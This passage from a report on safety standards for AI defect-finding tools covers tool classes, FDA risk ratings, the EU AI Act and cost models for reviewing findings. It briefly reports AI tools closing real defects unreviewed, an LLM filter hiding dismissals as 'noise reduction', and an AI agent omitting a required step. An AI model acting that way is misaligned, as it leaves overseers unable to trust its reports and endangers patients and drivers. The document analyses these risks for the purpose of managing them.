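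NVIDIA built the tool because its documents form too many pairs to compare by hand, and this creates another difficulty. People are presumably not comparing every pair, so most pairs have no complete human review for the tool to add to. Every inconsistency the tool finds in those pairs is still a gain, because nobody would compare them otherwise. The problem arises only if the safety case claims that the documents are consistent with one another, because the tool would then be the only evidence for most of that claim. TD1 is much easier to defend for the review of individual requirements, which engineers can still read in full.

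A company that wants to rely on TD1 should therefore record which requirements somebody reviewed before seeing the tool's results, and claim TD1 only for those. It should also repeat the classification whenever it shortens the review or reassigns the reviewers.

Sources disagree on whether relying on human review costs less than qualifying the tool. itemis recommends looking first at safeguards in the process, since a well-designed process can make qualification unnecessary, which it considers the cheapest option. Validas says manual checking can cost more than qualifying the tool, and expects tools that verify AI models to be at TCL3. Both can be right. If the project has to review the requirements anyway, TD1 costs little extra. But a company that bought the tool to avoid that review can't also count the review as a safeguard.

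### Tool classes in industrial systems

Many industrial safety systems come under IEC 61508, for example a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Part 3 covers software, including "off-line support tools", which engineers use during development and which do not run in the finished system. In a presentation for UL Solutions, EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, describes the three classes in the second edition:

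- **T1:** The tool produces nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. Examples are a text editor and a requirements tool that doesn't generate code.
- **T2:** The tool supports testing or verification of the design or code. Its errors can leave defects unrevealed but cannot directly create them in the executable software. Static analysers belong here.
- **T3:** The tool's output can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. An optimising compiler is an example.

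An AI tool that reads code and reports suspected defects is therefore T2, like a conventional analyser. If it also writes repairs that go into the code, it is T3, for which the standard requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation.

A tool that reviews requirements is harder to classify. It resembles the requirements tools listed under T1, but it does verification, which suggests T2. The choice matters because a T1 tool requires no qualification and no analysis of what its errors could do, even where they could affect safety, as EL-Sayed complains. Under clause 11 of ISO 26262, the same tool would be TI2. An industrial company would do better to treat it as T2, since missing an error in a requirement can be as dangerous as missing one in code.

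EL-Sayed also criticises the second edition for not scaling its tool requirements to the SIL. The third edition changes this. In the draft scheme he presented in November 2024, a tool that is meant to detect errors but can fail to do so has impact class 2. Its detection rating depends on where somebody would notice the tool's error:

- **TD1:** in the tool's direct input or output
- **TD2:** in data derived from that input or output
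- **TD3:** neither of these

These definitions are more precise than "high" and "medium" confidence, and they make a defect finder easier to rate. A missed defect is absent from the tool's output, so someone can notice it directly only by reviewing the same code or requirements the tool was given. A company that relies on tests of the finished program instead is working with derived data and gets TD2. NVIDIA counts both kinds of safeguard towards a single TD1 under ISO 26262, whereas the draft would separate them.

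The draft combines this rating with a functional safety impact from 1 to 4 to set the minimum level of evidence, called TUS. For a tool that detects errors, the levels are:

| Functional safety impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-2 |
| 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |

At TUS-1 the draft highly recommends a usage plan with a classification, and user documentation. TUS-2 adds an assessment of the tool in its context, configuration management, a record of past use and management of known problems. A company could do all of this for an LLM whose version it controls. At TUS-3 the draft also highly recommends a verified specification of the tool, which would be as difficult for a general-purpose model as TQL-4 is in aviation. So at the highest impact, a company that neither re-reviews the code nor tests for what the tool missed probably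 couldn't meet the draft's recommendations.

The new edition is nearly finished. According to a listing of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on part 3 closed on 13 November 2026, and the document was still in development. The new tool requirements are in Annex H, which the 2025 draft marks as normative, meaning compliance is compulsory. The details may differ from those EL-Sayed showed two years earlier, so a company should check the published annex before using the tables above.

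### Rail

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European standard EN 50716, covers software for signalling and for use on board trains, and replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657. It defines tool classes T1, T2 and T3 in nearly the same words as IEC 61508 and also gives static analysis tools as an example of T2. A defect finder for code would be T2 here too, and one for requirements raises the same doubt. The standard has five software integrity levels, from Basic Integrity up to SIL 4.

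EN 50716 also explains that it keeps roles independent so that people in different roles are less likely to share the same misconceptions or make the same mistakes. This is a good reason not to start the verifier and the developer from the same tool's list of findings, because both could overlook the same defect.

The standard's table of techniques for software architecture includes an entry on AI and machine learning. This has caused some confusion about whether the entry applies to development tools. A draft amendment to CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, circulated in April 2026, clarifies that the table covers functions that run in the railway system and does not apply directly to support tools. It adds that tools of all three classes can use AI techniques. A tool's class therefore depends on what the tool does, whether or not it contains a language model.

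The amendment introduces no new technical requirements. For cloud-based tools, it advises recording the versions of any models, data or external services that change over time, and planning how to reproduce results years later, for instance from a local copy. Hosted models need much the same precautions in aviation. The advice on reproducing results may be the hardest to follow, because trains stay in service for decades, longer than hosted models do. Comments were due by 26 June 2026, and the listing gives April 2027 as the publication date.

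### What is changing for cars and for AI tools

The third edition of ISO 26262 is at an earlier stage than that of IEC 61508. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), a 12-week ballot on the draft of part 8 opened on 14 October 2026 and should run until early January 2027. Part 8 still covers confidence in software tools. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would appear in 2027 and include updates on AI. For now, the 2018 edition applies. The draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition is published, so a project that classifies its tools today may never have to adopt it.

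ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, is of little use for defect finders because it covers AI inside the vehicle and the data used to develop it. Validas uses the specification's list of data properties, such as accuracy and completeness, to work out how tools that prepare training data might fail, then classifies those tools under clause 11. Car companies can apply clause 11 directly to an AI tool that reviews ordinary C code.

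ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was the first international document to cover AI both in safety functions and in their development. It gives an example classification with two dimensions, one of which is how a project uses the AI. Levels B1 and B2 on this dimension are for AI used only during development, and they differ in whether "automated decision-making" of the function is possible. Validas interprets B1 as covering AI that shapes code or tests that enter the product, and B2 as covering AI that assists engineers. On this reading, a tool that reports defects to a person is B2 and one that repairs the code is B1.

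The other dimension is how far existing safety standards can deal with the technology. They fully cover Class I but need additional methods for Class II. For Class III, according to the report, no adequate methods were known when it was published. The report predicts that deep learning models will fall into Class II or III more often than Class I. If an LLM is in Class III, the report gives no requirements for it, even at B2. Validas is more optimistic and holds that existing standards such as ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 can provide the necessary confidence in development tools. That seems right for a defect finder at TCL1, because the confidence comes from the human review, but it is much less convincing for a tool that replaces the review.

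ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts, is to take this work further. TR 5469 refers to using AI to design and develop safety-related functions. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of part 1 also includes using AI to verify them, which is what a defect finder does. Part 1 will contain not only descriptions but also requirements, to be used with the functional safety standards. In June 2026 ELISA listed an Appendix C in the draft that deals with classifying and qualifying AI tools. This appendix could give companies their first international rules written for that purpose.

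Those rules are not ready to use. According to the latest status available, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so a company should not base a tool's classification on Appendix C yet.

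## How a human check lowers a tool's risk class for medical device makers

A medical device maker needs less evidence that an AI tool works if a qualified person checks the tool's results before anyone relies on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates this with two restocking systems that differ only in whether a person checks the materials. The same reasoning applies to an AI defect finder's false alarms, but it applies to missed defects only if somebody also reviews the code itself.

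### The duty to validate quality software

ISO 13485 is the international standard for device makers' quality management systems, the procedures and records a company uses to control its work from design to complaint handling. Clause 4.1.6 requires written procedures for validating the software used in that system. According to the text quoted in Greenlight Guru's *Understanding the New Requirements for QMS Software Validation in ISO 13485:2016*, the company must validate each program before first use and, as appropriate, after changes to the program or how it is used. The effort must be proportionate to the risk of using the software, including any effect on whether the product meets its specifications. Clauses 7.5.6 and 7.6 impose the same duty for software used in production and service, and for software used to monitor or measure.

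The FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) made these clauses part of US law when it took effect on 2 February 2026. It added the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 to 21 CFR Part 820, the federal regulation on device makers' quality systems. The FDA considers the standard's requirements, taken as a whole, substantially similar to the old ones. Manufacturers already had to validate such software, so the main change for them is which text an inspector will cite.

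### How FDA rates the risk of a tool

A day later, FDA issued guidance on meeting this duty, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which updates a September 2025 version to match the new regulation. "Computer software assurance" means establishing confidence that software is fit for its intended use, with no more effort than the risk calls for. FDA says manufacturers can assess AI and machine learning tools this way.

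The manufacturer first identifies the software's intended use. Software that automates inspection or maintains a quality record is directly part of production or the quality system. Software that tests those systems supports them and often carries less risk, but it still needs validation. Email and accounting programs generally need none. Because one product can have several uses, FDA recommends examining each feature separately. For example, a spreadsheet in which staff only record the temperatures of a curing process is low risk, but a custom formula that monitors the process may need further validation. A defect finder that lists findings, closes some of them and drafts repairs has at least three features to assess.

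The manufacturer then asks how each feature could fail. FDA wants it to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even if unlikely, such as a power cut. False alarms and missed defects are foreseeable for any defect finder, so they belong in the analysis even if the vendor reports high accuracy.

The company then rates each feature as "high process risk" if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, and as "not high" otherwise, although it may use finer grades such as "intermediate" or "low". FDA generally rates a feature high if, "with limited or no additional human awareness or review", it measures, inspects or analyses a product or process, or decides whether that product or process is acceptable.

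The restocking example shows how much that review matters. A company's planning software automatically orders materials and delivers them to production. It might deliver the wrong ones, which would be a quality problem, but a qualified person checks the materials before production uses them and should reject any that are wrong. The manufacturer therefore rates the risk as intermediate. In a second company, similar software also checks the materials, and no qualified person does. That manufacturer rates the risk as high because a mix-up could end up in a device.

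The rating determines how much evidence the manufacturer should collect. The effort should match the harm that a failure could do to a patient or user if the process risk is high, and otherwise the disruption to production or the quality system. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider scripted testing, in which testers follow recorded test cases, for high-risk features and unscripted testing for the rest, but it allows either kind for any feature. In an unscripted test, a tester might use experience of past failures to guess where the software will go wrong. The manufacturer can also count the vendor's own validation, later inspection or testing, and monitoring of the software in use as evidence. For some low-risk features, the vendor's work may be enough.

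Finally, the manufacturer keeps a record of the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems found and the conclusion, along with who did the testing and when. FDA prefers system logs and other digital records to screenshots and paper. FDA's short sample record covers a spreadsheet that graphs quality problems. The tester tried the main functions without a script and found that typing text into a number field caused an error. The company then restricted the field to numbers, and the tester repeated the tests.

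### Listing findings and closing them

FDA's guidance has no example of an AI defect finder, so any rating is an inference from its other examples. Suppose the maker of an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, runs a tool on the pump's code and the tool finds 100 suspected defects. The tool can either list all 100 for engineers to decide on, or close 60 as false alarms and pass on only 40. Suppose 4 of those 60 are real defects.

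A tool that closes findings on its own is like the restocking system that checks its own deliveries. Nobody reviews the 4 real defects it closes, so they stay in the pump. The record makes this worse because it shows a disposition for each defect, and a later reader may assume an engineer made it. Under FDA's criterion, the closing feature is a high process risk.

If an engineer has to confirm each closure before it takes effect, this resembles the first restocking system and the rating can come down. Checking a sample helps much less, because an engineer who reviews a random 15 of the 60 closures will on average see only one of the 4 real defects. FDA's criterion covers "limited" review as well as no review, so a sample check probably isn't enough to lower the rating.

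Some tools close findings under another name. For example, the two-stage tool in *When Agents Do Not Stop* used an LLM to discard most of the first stage's candidates. If a manufacturer's engineers used to inspect every alarm from a conventional analyser and now see only those an LLM passes on, the manufacturer has handed the LLM the decision to dismiss most of them. It should assess that filter as a feature that closes findings, even if the filter appears in the product's menu as "noise reduction".

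A tool that lists all 100 findings seems to fit the first restocking example only in part. An engineer decides on each finding but never sees the defects that the tool failed to report, whereas the qualified person in the example checks all the materials before use.

In another FDA example, which is closer to this problem, a manufacturer uses software to manage nonconformances, cases where a product doesn't meet its requirements. When the product has left the manufacturer's control, the software prompts the user to decide whether to correct or remove it. A person makes this decision, yet the manufacturer rates the prompt as a high process risk, because if it fails to appear, a necessary correction may not be started. The human check doesn't lower the rating, because the same failure prevents the check.

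The same software also creates the nonconformance record and assigns someone to deal with it. Although these operations could also fail, the manufacturer rates them as not high risk because staff have other ways to contain the nonconforming product: they separate it, label it and alert line management. A full manual review of the code could provide a similar safeguard for a defect finder.

Applied to the pump, these examples suggest the following ratings:

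| How the company uses the tool | Failure that matters most | Closest FDA example | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lists findings, and engineers review all the code anyway | It misses a defect | Creating a nonconformance record | Not high |
| It lists findings, and engineers read only the code it flags | It misses a defect | Prompt to correct or remove a product | High |
| It proposes closures, and an engineer confirms each one | It proposes closing a real defect | Restocking with a human check | Not high |
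| It closes findings itself | It closes a real defect | Restocking without a human check | High |

A company may need two of these rows at once, because a human check on one feature doesn't lower the risk of another. If engineers confirm every closure but no longer read the code that the tool did not flag, the listing feature is high risk but the closing feature is not.

A manufacturer can still use a tool with a high risk rating, but it needs much more evidence. For the prompt, the manufacturer in FDA's example writes a detailed test protocol that covers the possible interactions and failures. It also repeats tests in various scenarios to show that the function works reliably, and an authorized person signs the record. An LLM would have difficulty passing the repeated tests because its findings can change from run to run. For a feature that is not rated high risk, a vendor assessment and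 some exploratory testing may be enough.

The record for the pump tool should name the check that justifies its rating. "An engineer reviews the output" is too vague because it fits both of the table's first two rows. "An engineer reviews every function against its requirements, whether or not the tool reports anything" fits only the first row, and an auditor can compare it with what engineers do.

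### Which rules reach a tool that reads device code

The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. The manufacturer must still validate its quality system software, because the regulation requires it.

The guidance gives no recommendations on verifying or validating the device's own software during design. For that, FDA refers manufacturers to its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which remains in force except for its section on production and quality system software. Under that document, planning, verification, testing, traceability and configuration management together support the conclusion that software is validated. A "not high" rating for the defect finder is therefore not evidence that the pump's code is sound, and it does not justify skipping any of this work.

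The guidance mentions development tools, but mainly those for testing or monitoring the software of production and quality systems. In one example, a developer uses a debugger, a program for stepping through code, while writing software that will manage corrective actions. FDA considers the debugger outside the quality system requirements because it isn't integrated with production or the quality system, and the developer removes all debugger content before the software goes into use. A device maker could plausibly argue that its defect finder should be treated the same way if a programmer consults it informally while writing code, but that argument is hard to defend once the company's procedures name the tool as part of code review or its results go into the verification records.

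ISO's *Medical device software* (2017), a technical report known as ISO/TR 80002-2, is clearer about such tools. It explains how to validate the software that ISO 13485 covers, and its scope includes any software for device design and testing. It excludes software that is a medical device or part of one. To decide whether a tool needs validation, the manufacturer asks two main questions:

- Could a failure or hidden flaw in the tool affect the safety or quality of a device?
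- Does the tool automate or carry out an activity that the regulations require?

A tool is in scope if it meets any one of the tests. A defect finder that replaces part of a required code review meets the second test, and probably the first as well. The result is less certain for a tool that only adds suggestions to a complete review. ISO recommends treating such doubtful cases as in scope, which adds little work here because the validation can be light when the risk is low.

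Clause 4.1.6 thus very likely applies to a defect finder used in the design process, even when the code it reads belongs to a device. FDA's restocking logic is a reasonable way to decide how much validation the tool needs, but FDA has not confirmed this use of it. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that speakers at a legal conference wanted the agency to explain how it would regulate AI that helps develop or make a product but is not part of it.

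### Safety classes for the device's software

The code itself comes under IEC 62304, the standard for how manufacturers develop and maintain medical device software. According to IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015), it applies both to software inside a device and to software that is itself a device, but does not cover validation or final release of the device. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, explains its three safety classes:

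| Class | Worst harm the software could cause | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Software requirements, system tests and release |
| B | Injury, but not serious | Also the architecture and the verification of the code |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also the detailed design |

These definitions are simplified. Software also belongs in class A if measures outside it keep the risk acceptable. If the manufacturer doesn't classify its software, class C applies.

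The classes apply to device software, so a defect finder does not become class C by reading class C code. In class B or C, however, it may replace part of the code verification that the standard requires, while class A may have no such requirement. Under the standard, the development plan should also specify tools. The Johner Institute counts code analysis tools among these, so a defect finder that engineers use routinely should appear in the plan.

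A human check can also lower a safety class, but it has to protect the patient while the device is in use. In one of the Johner Institute's examples, a user checks the values from the software before the device or anyone else acts on them. An engineer who checks a defect finder's reports works during development and can't intervene when the finished pump calculates a wrong dose, so this check doesn't lower the pump's class. A clean report from the tool doesn't lower it either, because the manufacturer must assume for classification that the software will fail.

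When a manufacturer counts a person's check as protection, it has to verify that the check works, usually with usability tests. In its restocking example, FDA includes no such step and expects the qualified person to reject the wrong materials. That assumption is fair when the person is comparing materials with an order, but less safe when an engineer has to judge an LLM's fluent explanation of why a suspected defect is harmless. A company that lowers a tool's rating because of such a check would do well to test its reviewers, for instance by including some wrongly closed findings among those they have to confirm.

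A second edition of IEC 62304 will probably reduce the three classes to two levels. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes Level I as essentially the old class A and Level II as a replacement for B and C. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group had dealt with almost 1,500 comments and was preparing another committee draft. The institute thought publication might slip to 2029. A German standards committee is discussing whether manufacturers could keep something like the old classes B and C within Level II, which would let them keep working much as they do now.

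The current edition also has requirements for resolving problems, which apply once an engineer confirms a finding.

### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA has told at least one company that a person must clear everything its AI produces. In October 2025, the agency inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. In a warning letter dated 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), it objected that the company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records without properly reviewing them. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, any output or recommendation must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit, the group responsible for approving or rejecting its work.

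FDA's drug centre issued the letter about drug manufacturing documents, citing the drug regulations 21 CFR 211.22 and 211.100 and section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Device makers come under Part 820 instead. The letter therefore does not require a device maker to have an engineer clear every finding that a tool reports in a pump's code, though that may still be good practice.

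AI was also only part of the case. The inspector found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026) examined five FDA documents that mention companies' use of AI. In each, AI was one of eight or nine observations, and the others included more serious, better-established violations. A lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* called the case a traditional enforcement action in which AI was heavily involved.

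FDA's drug centre has since made the demand more general. Its acting director, Michael Davis, said that an expert from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any AI output before a company acts on it, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). The article discusses how much review this means in practice. If companies could review less when a tool had proved reliable, they would have a reason to invest in better tools. Without clear rules, quality staff have little reason to review less, because FDA could hold them responsible for whatever they missed. The software assurance guidance gives device makers somewhat more direction by tying effort to risk, but it also doesn't define how thorough the qualified person's check must be.

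According to the letter, Purolea distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, a step the regulations require. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. FDA did not accept this excuse and cited it as an example of overreliance on AI. A device maker that misses a defect because its tool didn't report it should not expect FDA to be more lenient.

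A reviewer could have confirmed that every procedure the AI wrote was accurate and still not prevented this violation, because one procedure was missing. To find the gap, someone had to start from the regulation and check whether the company had met each requirement.

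## Matching the review to the consequences of failure

How carefully someone should check an AI-reported defect depends on what the company will do with the finding and what the software controls. FDA's drug centre wants an expert to clear every AI output before a company acts on it. For software defects, that rule would be too strict when a tool only opens a problem report, and too loose when a single engineer can dismiss a fault in a brake controller.

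### Should a person check every finding?

The most cautious approach is to keep people involved until the rules for qualifying tools are updated for AI. Olivier Charrier of Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft and other machines, told an ELISA workshop in June 2026, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop." Charrier was discussing AI tools in general and did not explicitly say that a person must check each output, but the slides give good reasons for doing so. AI results are probabilistic, it may be impossible to explain how a tool reached them, and it is unclear whether anyone can estimate how many false alarms and missed defects to expect. This last reason is the most persuasive, because a company that doesn't know a tool's error rates can't tell which findings are safe to handle without a person.

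Reviewers may also know things that the tool doesn't. *AI Finds the Holes*, from the engineer's newsletter Tech Trenches, argues that only someone who knows the code can judge whether a suspected defect in it is dangerous. It points out that AI companies also have people check their tools' findings. When OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits ran models on 19 open-source projects, Trail of Bits engineers checked every finding before a maintainer saw it. Anthropic's Claude Code Security re-examines its own results and gives each one a confidence rating, but still sends every finding to a person for approval. OpenAI and Anthropic would both gain from a tool that needed no human checker, so their decision to keep one is some evidence that the check is needed.

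Accountability is another reason. For their thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed people working on automotive software and AI safety. In a second round of six interviews, participants insisted on keeping a human in the loop because a human is accountable. They considered both people and AI fallible, but thought people were the lesser risk for now. Six interviews can't establish whether people or AI make fewer mistakes, but they help explain why a company might want a named engineer responsible for each decision.

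The drawback is the amount of work. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic logged 23,019 issues in a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Developers at Tencent needed 10 to 20 minutes per alarm. At that rate, checking all of Anthropic's issues would take about 3,800 to 7,700 hours, or roughly two to four years of one engineer's work. Anthropic now sends each project only as many findings as its maintainers can handle. A company that requires someone to check every finding may not have enough people to do it.

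Those who favour proportionate review would concentrate reviewers' time where mistakes do most harm. EASA wants assurance effort to match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. An engineer who has to clear 80 findings in a day does not have a realistic role and may give a serious defect the same six minutes as a misspelt message. But proportionate review only works if someone grades the consequences correctly. The grade should come from the component's hazard analysis, because the tool's own severity rating is part of the output under review.

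A third option is to let the tool act by itself when there is enough evidence, such as measured performance, that it is right. Tech Trenches reports that more than nine in ten of the high-severity findings Anthropic assessed were real, although the company had assessed only a small share of everything it flagged. If a tool did as well on a manufacturer's own code, asking an engineer to confirm each finding before opening a problem report would add little. This figure doesn't support automatic dismissal, however, because it covers only the findings the tool reported, not those it filtered out.

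Evidence that a machine can check is stronger. If the tool supplies an input that crashes the brake controller, a test system can replay it and confirm the finding without relying on anyone's opinion. A sound analyser may also be able to prove that a divisor is never zero, which would justify dismissing a division-by-zero warning. An engineer still has to check the proof's assumptions, such as that the sensor never sends a value outside its stated range. The proof also needs a precise statement of what the code should do, which may not exist for many of the findings that make an LLM useful.

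Human review should therefore not be required for every finding at every step. A tool can open reports by itself, and a reproducible crash can confirm a report without human review. Only a person should be able to dismiss a finding in highly critical software or approve a change to the code.

### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight of these tools?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it almost certainly doesn't apply to a defect finder that engineers use only during development. An AI system can count as high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because Annex III of the Act lists its use.

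The product rule covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component is, or is intended to be, part of the product. A defect finder runs on an engineer's computer and never becomes part of the infusion pump whose code it reads. This suggests that the rule doesn't cover defect finders, though the guidelines don't mention development tools. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

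The definition of a safety component requires "a component of a product or of an AI system", and a separate development tool is not a component of the pump whose code it checks. There is still an argument that the tool is a safety component. A component also counts as one if its failure endangers people, and the draft guidelines include false negatives among such failures. A missed defect in a pump's code could endanger a patient. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes quality control from the definition of a safety function only where it concerns aspects unrelated to safety, so the exclusion would not cover checking a pump's code for dangerous defects.

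According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, Annex III includes safety components used in managing and operating critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. A tool that reviews a waterworks' control software before installation doesn't manage or operate the waterworks. The same model could fall under Annex III if the company used it to watch the running plant for abnormal behaviour, which the draft guidelines give as an example of a safety function.

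A company could also bring the tool under Article 14 by accident. Legal 500 lists applications that monitor or evaluate employees' performance among typical high-risk systems. A manager who ranks programmers by the number of defects the tool finds in their code may be using it this way. The tool could still be classified as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision.

Article 14 does not apply directly even to AI inside an aircraft, car or train. The laws for these products are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section. The July regulation moved machinery to Section B as well, and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain in Section A, where Article 14 can apply directly to AI in them.

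No high-risk system has to comply with Article 14 yet. The July regulation postponed compliance to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the supporting standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

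Article 4 does cover ordinary development tools. Since February 2025, it has required companies that use AI systems to attend to their staff's AI literacy. Under the amended wording, they must take measures to support it but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Teaching reviewers what a defect finder tends to miss would be a sensible way to comply.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a useful model for a company's own rules. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which at least two people must separately verify a result before anyone acts on it. So the Act doesn't require someone to check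 every output of most high-risk AI systems.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, because this does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A manufacturer controls much of that context, including how many findings a reviewer gets in a day.

### What a wrong decision costs

When the stakes are high, dismissing a finding deserves more care than confirming it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each finding in a brake controller has a 0.3 probability of being real. Ignoring a real defect costs 1,000,000 on average, while acting on a false alarm costs 20,000 because engineers change and retest code that had nothing wrong with it.

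If the company acts on every finding, it loses money only on the false alarms. The expected loss per finding is:

0.7 × 20,000 = 14,000

Now suppose a reviewer checks each finding first. The reviewer recognises every false alarm but wrongly dismisses 10% of the real defects:

0.3 × 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 30,000

The review more than doubles the expected loss, even though the reviewer judges 97% of findings correctly. It lowers the loss only if the reviewer wrongly dismisses less than about 4.7% (14,000 ÷ 300,000) of the real defects.

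For a log viewer, a program technicians use to read diagnostic files, ignoring a real defect might cost 2,000 and acting on a false alarm 500. If 30% of findings are still real, acting on all of them loses an average of 0.7 × 500 = 350 per finding. The same reviewer, who wrongly dismisses 10% of real defects, reduces that loss to 0.3 × 0.10 × 2,000 = 60, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than 290 per finding. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, a reviewer could wrongly dismiss up to 58% of real defects before review became worse than no review.

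The same costs determine how sure a reviewer should be before dismissing a finding. Let *q* be the probability that the finding is real, given everything the reviewer has learned. For the brake controller, the expected loss is *q* × 1,000,000 from dismissing the finding and (1 − *q*) × 20,000 from acting on it. These are equal when *q* is about 2%, so the reviewer should dismiss a brake controller finding only if there is less than a 2% chance that it is real. For the log viewer, the threshold is 20%.

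Adding a second reviewer can make things much better or worse, depending on the rule they follow. Suppose both wrongly reject 10% of real defects, make their mistakes independently and recognise every false alarm:

| Rule for the brake controller | Real defects wrongly dismissed | Expected loss per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every finding | 0% | 14,000 |
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 30,000 |
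| Act only if both reviewers confirm | 19% | 57,000 |
| Dismiss only if both reviewers agree to dismiss | 1% | 3,000 |

If two engineers must both confirm a finding, either one can mistakenly dismiss a real defect, even though the rule looks rigorous. Requiring both to agree before a finding is dismissed takes the same engineers the same amount of time, and the expected loss is 19 times lower. A company that wants to be stricter about critical software should therefore start with its rules for dismissing findings.

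The expected loss is 3,000 only if the two reviewers judge independently. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and accepts half of the wrong dismissals, the company still dismisses 5% of the real defects. The expected loss is then 15,000, slightly more than if nobody had reviewed the findings.

A more precise tool strengthens the case against letting one person dismiss findings. If 90% of findings are real, acting on all of them loses only 2,000 per finding, compared with 90,000 per finding when a single reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of the real defects. People often relax the rules when a tool becomes more accurate, but they should relax only the rules for confirming findings.

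### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is that a fix can introduce a new defect. Suppose 2% of code changes introduce one that costs 1,000,000. If the company changes the code for every finding, this adds 20,000 to the expected loss, bringing it to 34,000. With the single reviewer, only 27% of findings lead to a change, so the expected loss is 35,400, which is almost the same. If 3% of changes introduce such a defect, the single reviewer is the better choice, with an expected loss of 38,100 compared with 44,000 for changing the code every time.

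Fixes written by AI may be riskier than that. Tech Trenches cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders by Lightrun, a company that sells debugging tools, in which 43% of AI-generated code changes needed manual debugging in production after passing earlier tests. Most of those problems were presumably not dangerous, and the survey wasn't about safety-critical software. Still, the result is a good reason not to let a tool that finds defects install its own fixes.

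"Acting" on a finding in a brake controller should therefore mean keeping it open and investigating it, with a separate check before anyone changes the code. The company then avoids dismissing a real defect too hastily or rewriting sound code because of a false alarm.

The calculation also assumes that there are enough engineers to investigate every finding. Suppose a tool reports 300 findings a month and the team can investigate 100. The other 200 wait, and on average 60 of them are real defects. A defect waiting in the queue does as much harm as a dismissed one, so the team should start with the components whose failure would be worst. It should leave the other findings open, because automatically closing them after 90 days would dismiss real defects that nobody had examined. If the queue keeps growing, the company needs to add reviewers or configure the tool to report fewer kinds of defect.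 If it reconfigures the tool, it should record that the tool now checks for less.

Some harms, especially deaths and injuries, are hard to express in money. The 1,000,000 has to be an average, because a later test may catch some wrongly dismissed defects cheaply. A company that doesn't trust its figures can try several, and the case for strict dismissal rules is secure if it holds for every plausible cost of a missed defect. The calculation also leaves out defects that the tool did not report.

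### Who should decide what

The table applies this reasoning to four actions. "Required" means the sector's safety standard requires the action, and "Proposed" means the action is a recommendation. The columns match the sectors' scales only roughly. For example, an ASIL also reflects how often a dangerous situation arises and whether the driver can control it.

| Action | High: level A or B, ASIL C or D, SIL 3 or 4, class C | Medium: level C, ASIL A or B, SIL 1 or 2, class B | Low: level D, class A |
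|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the finding | **Proposed:** two engineers who did not write the code and judge separately; a test, analysis or proof that the fault cannot occur | **Proposed:** one engineer who did not write the code; a written reason that cites the code or requirement | **Proposed:** any engineer who knows the code, including its author; a short reason; someone else rechecks a sample |
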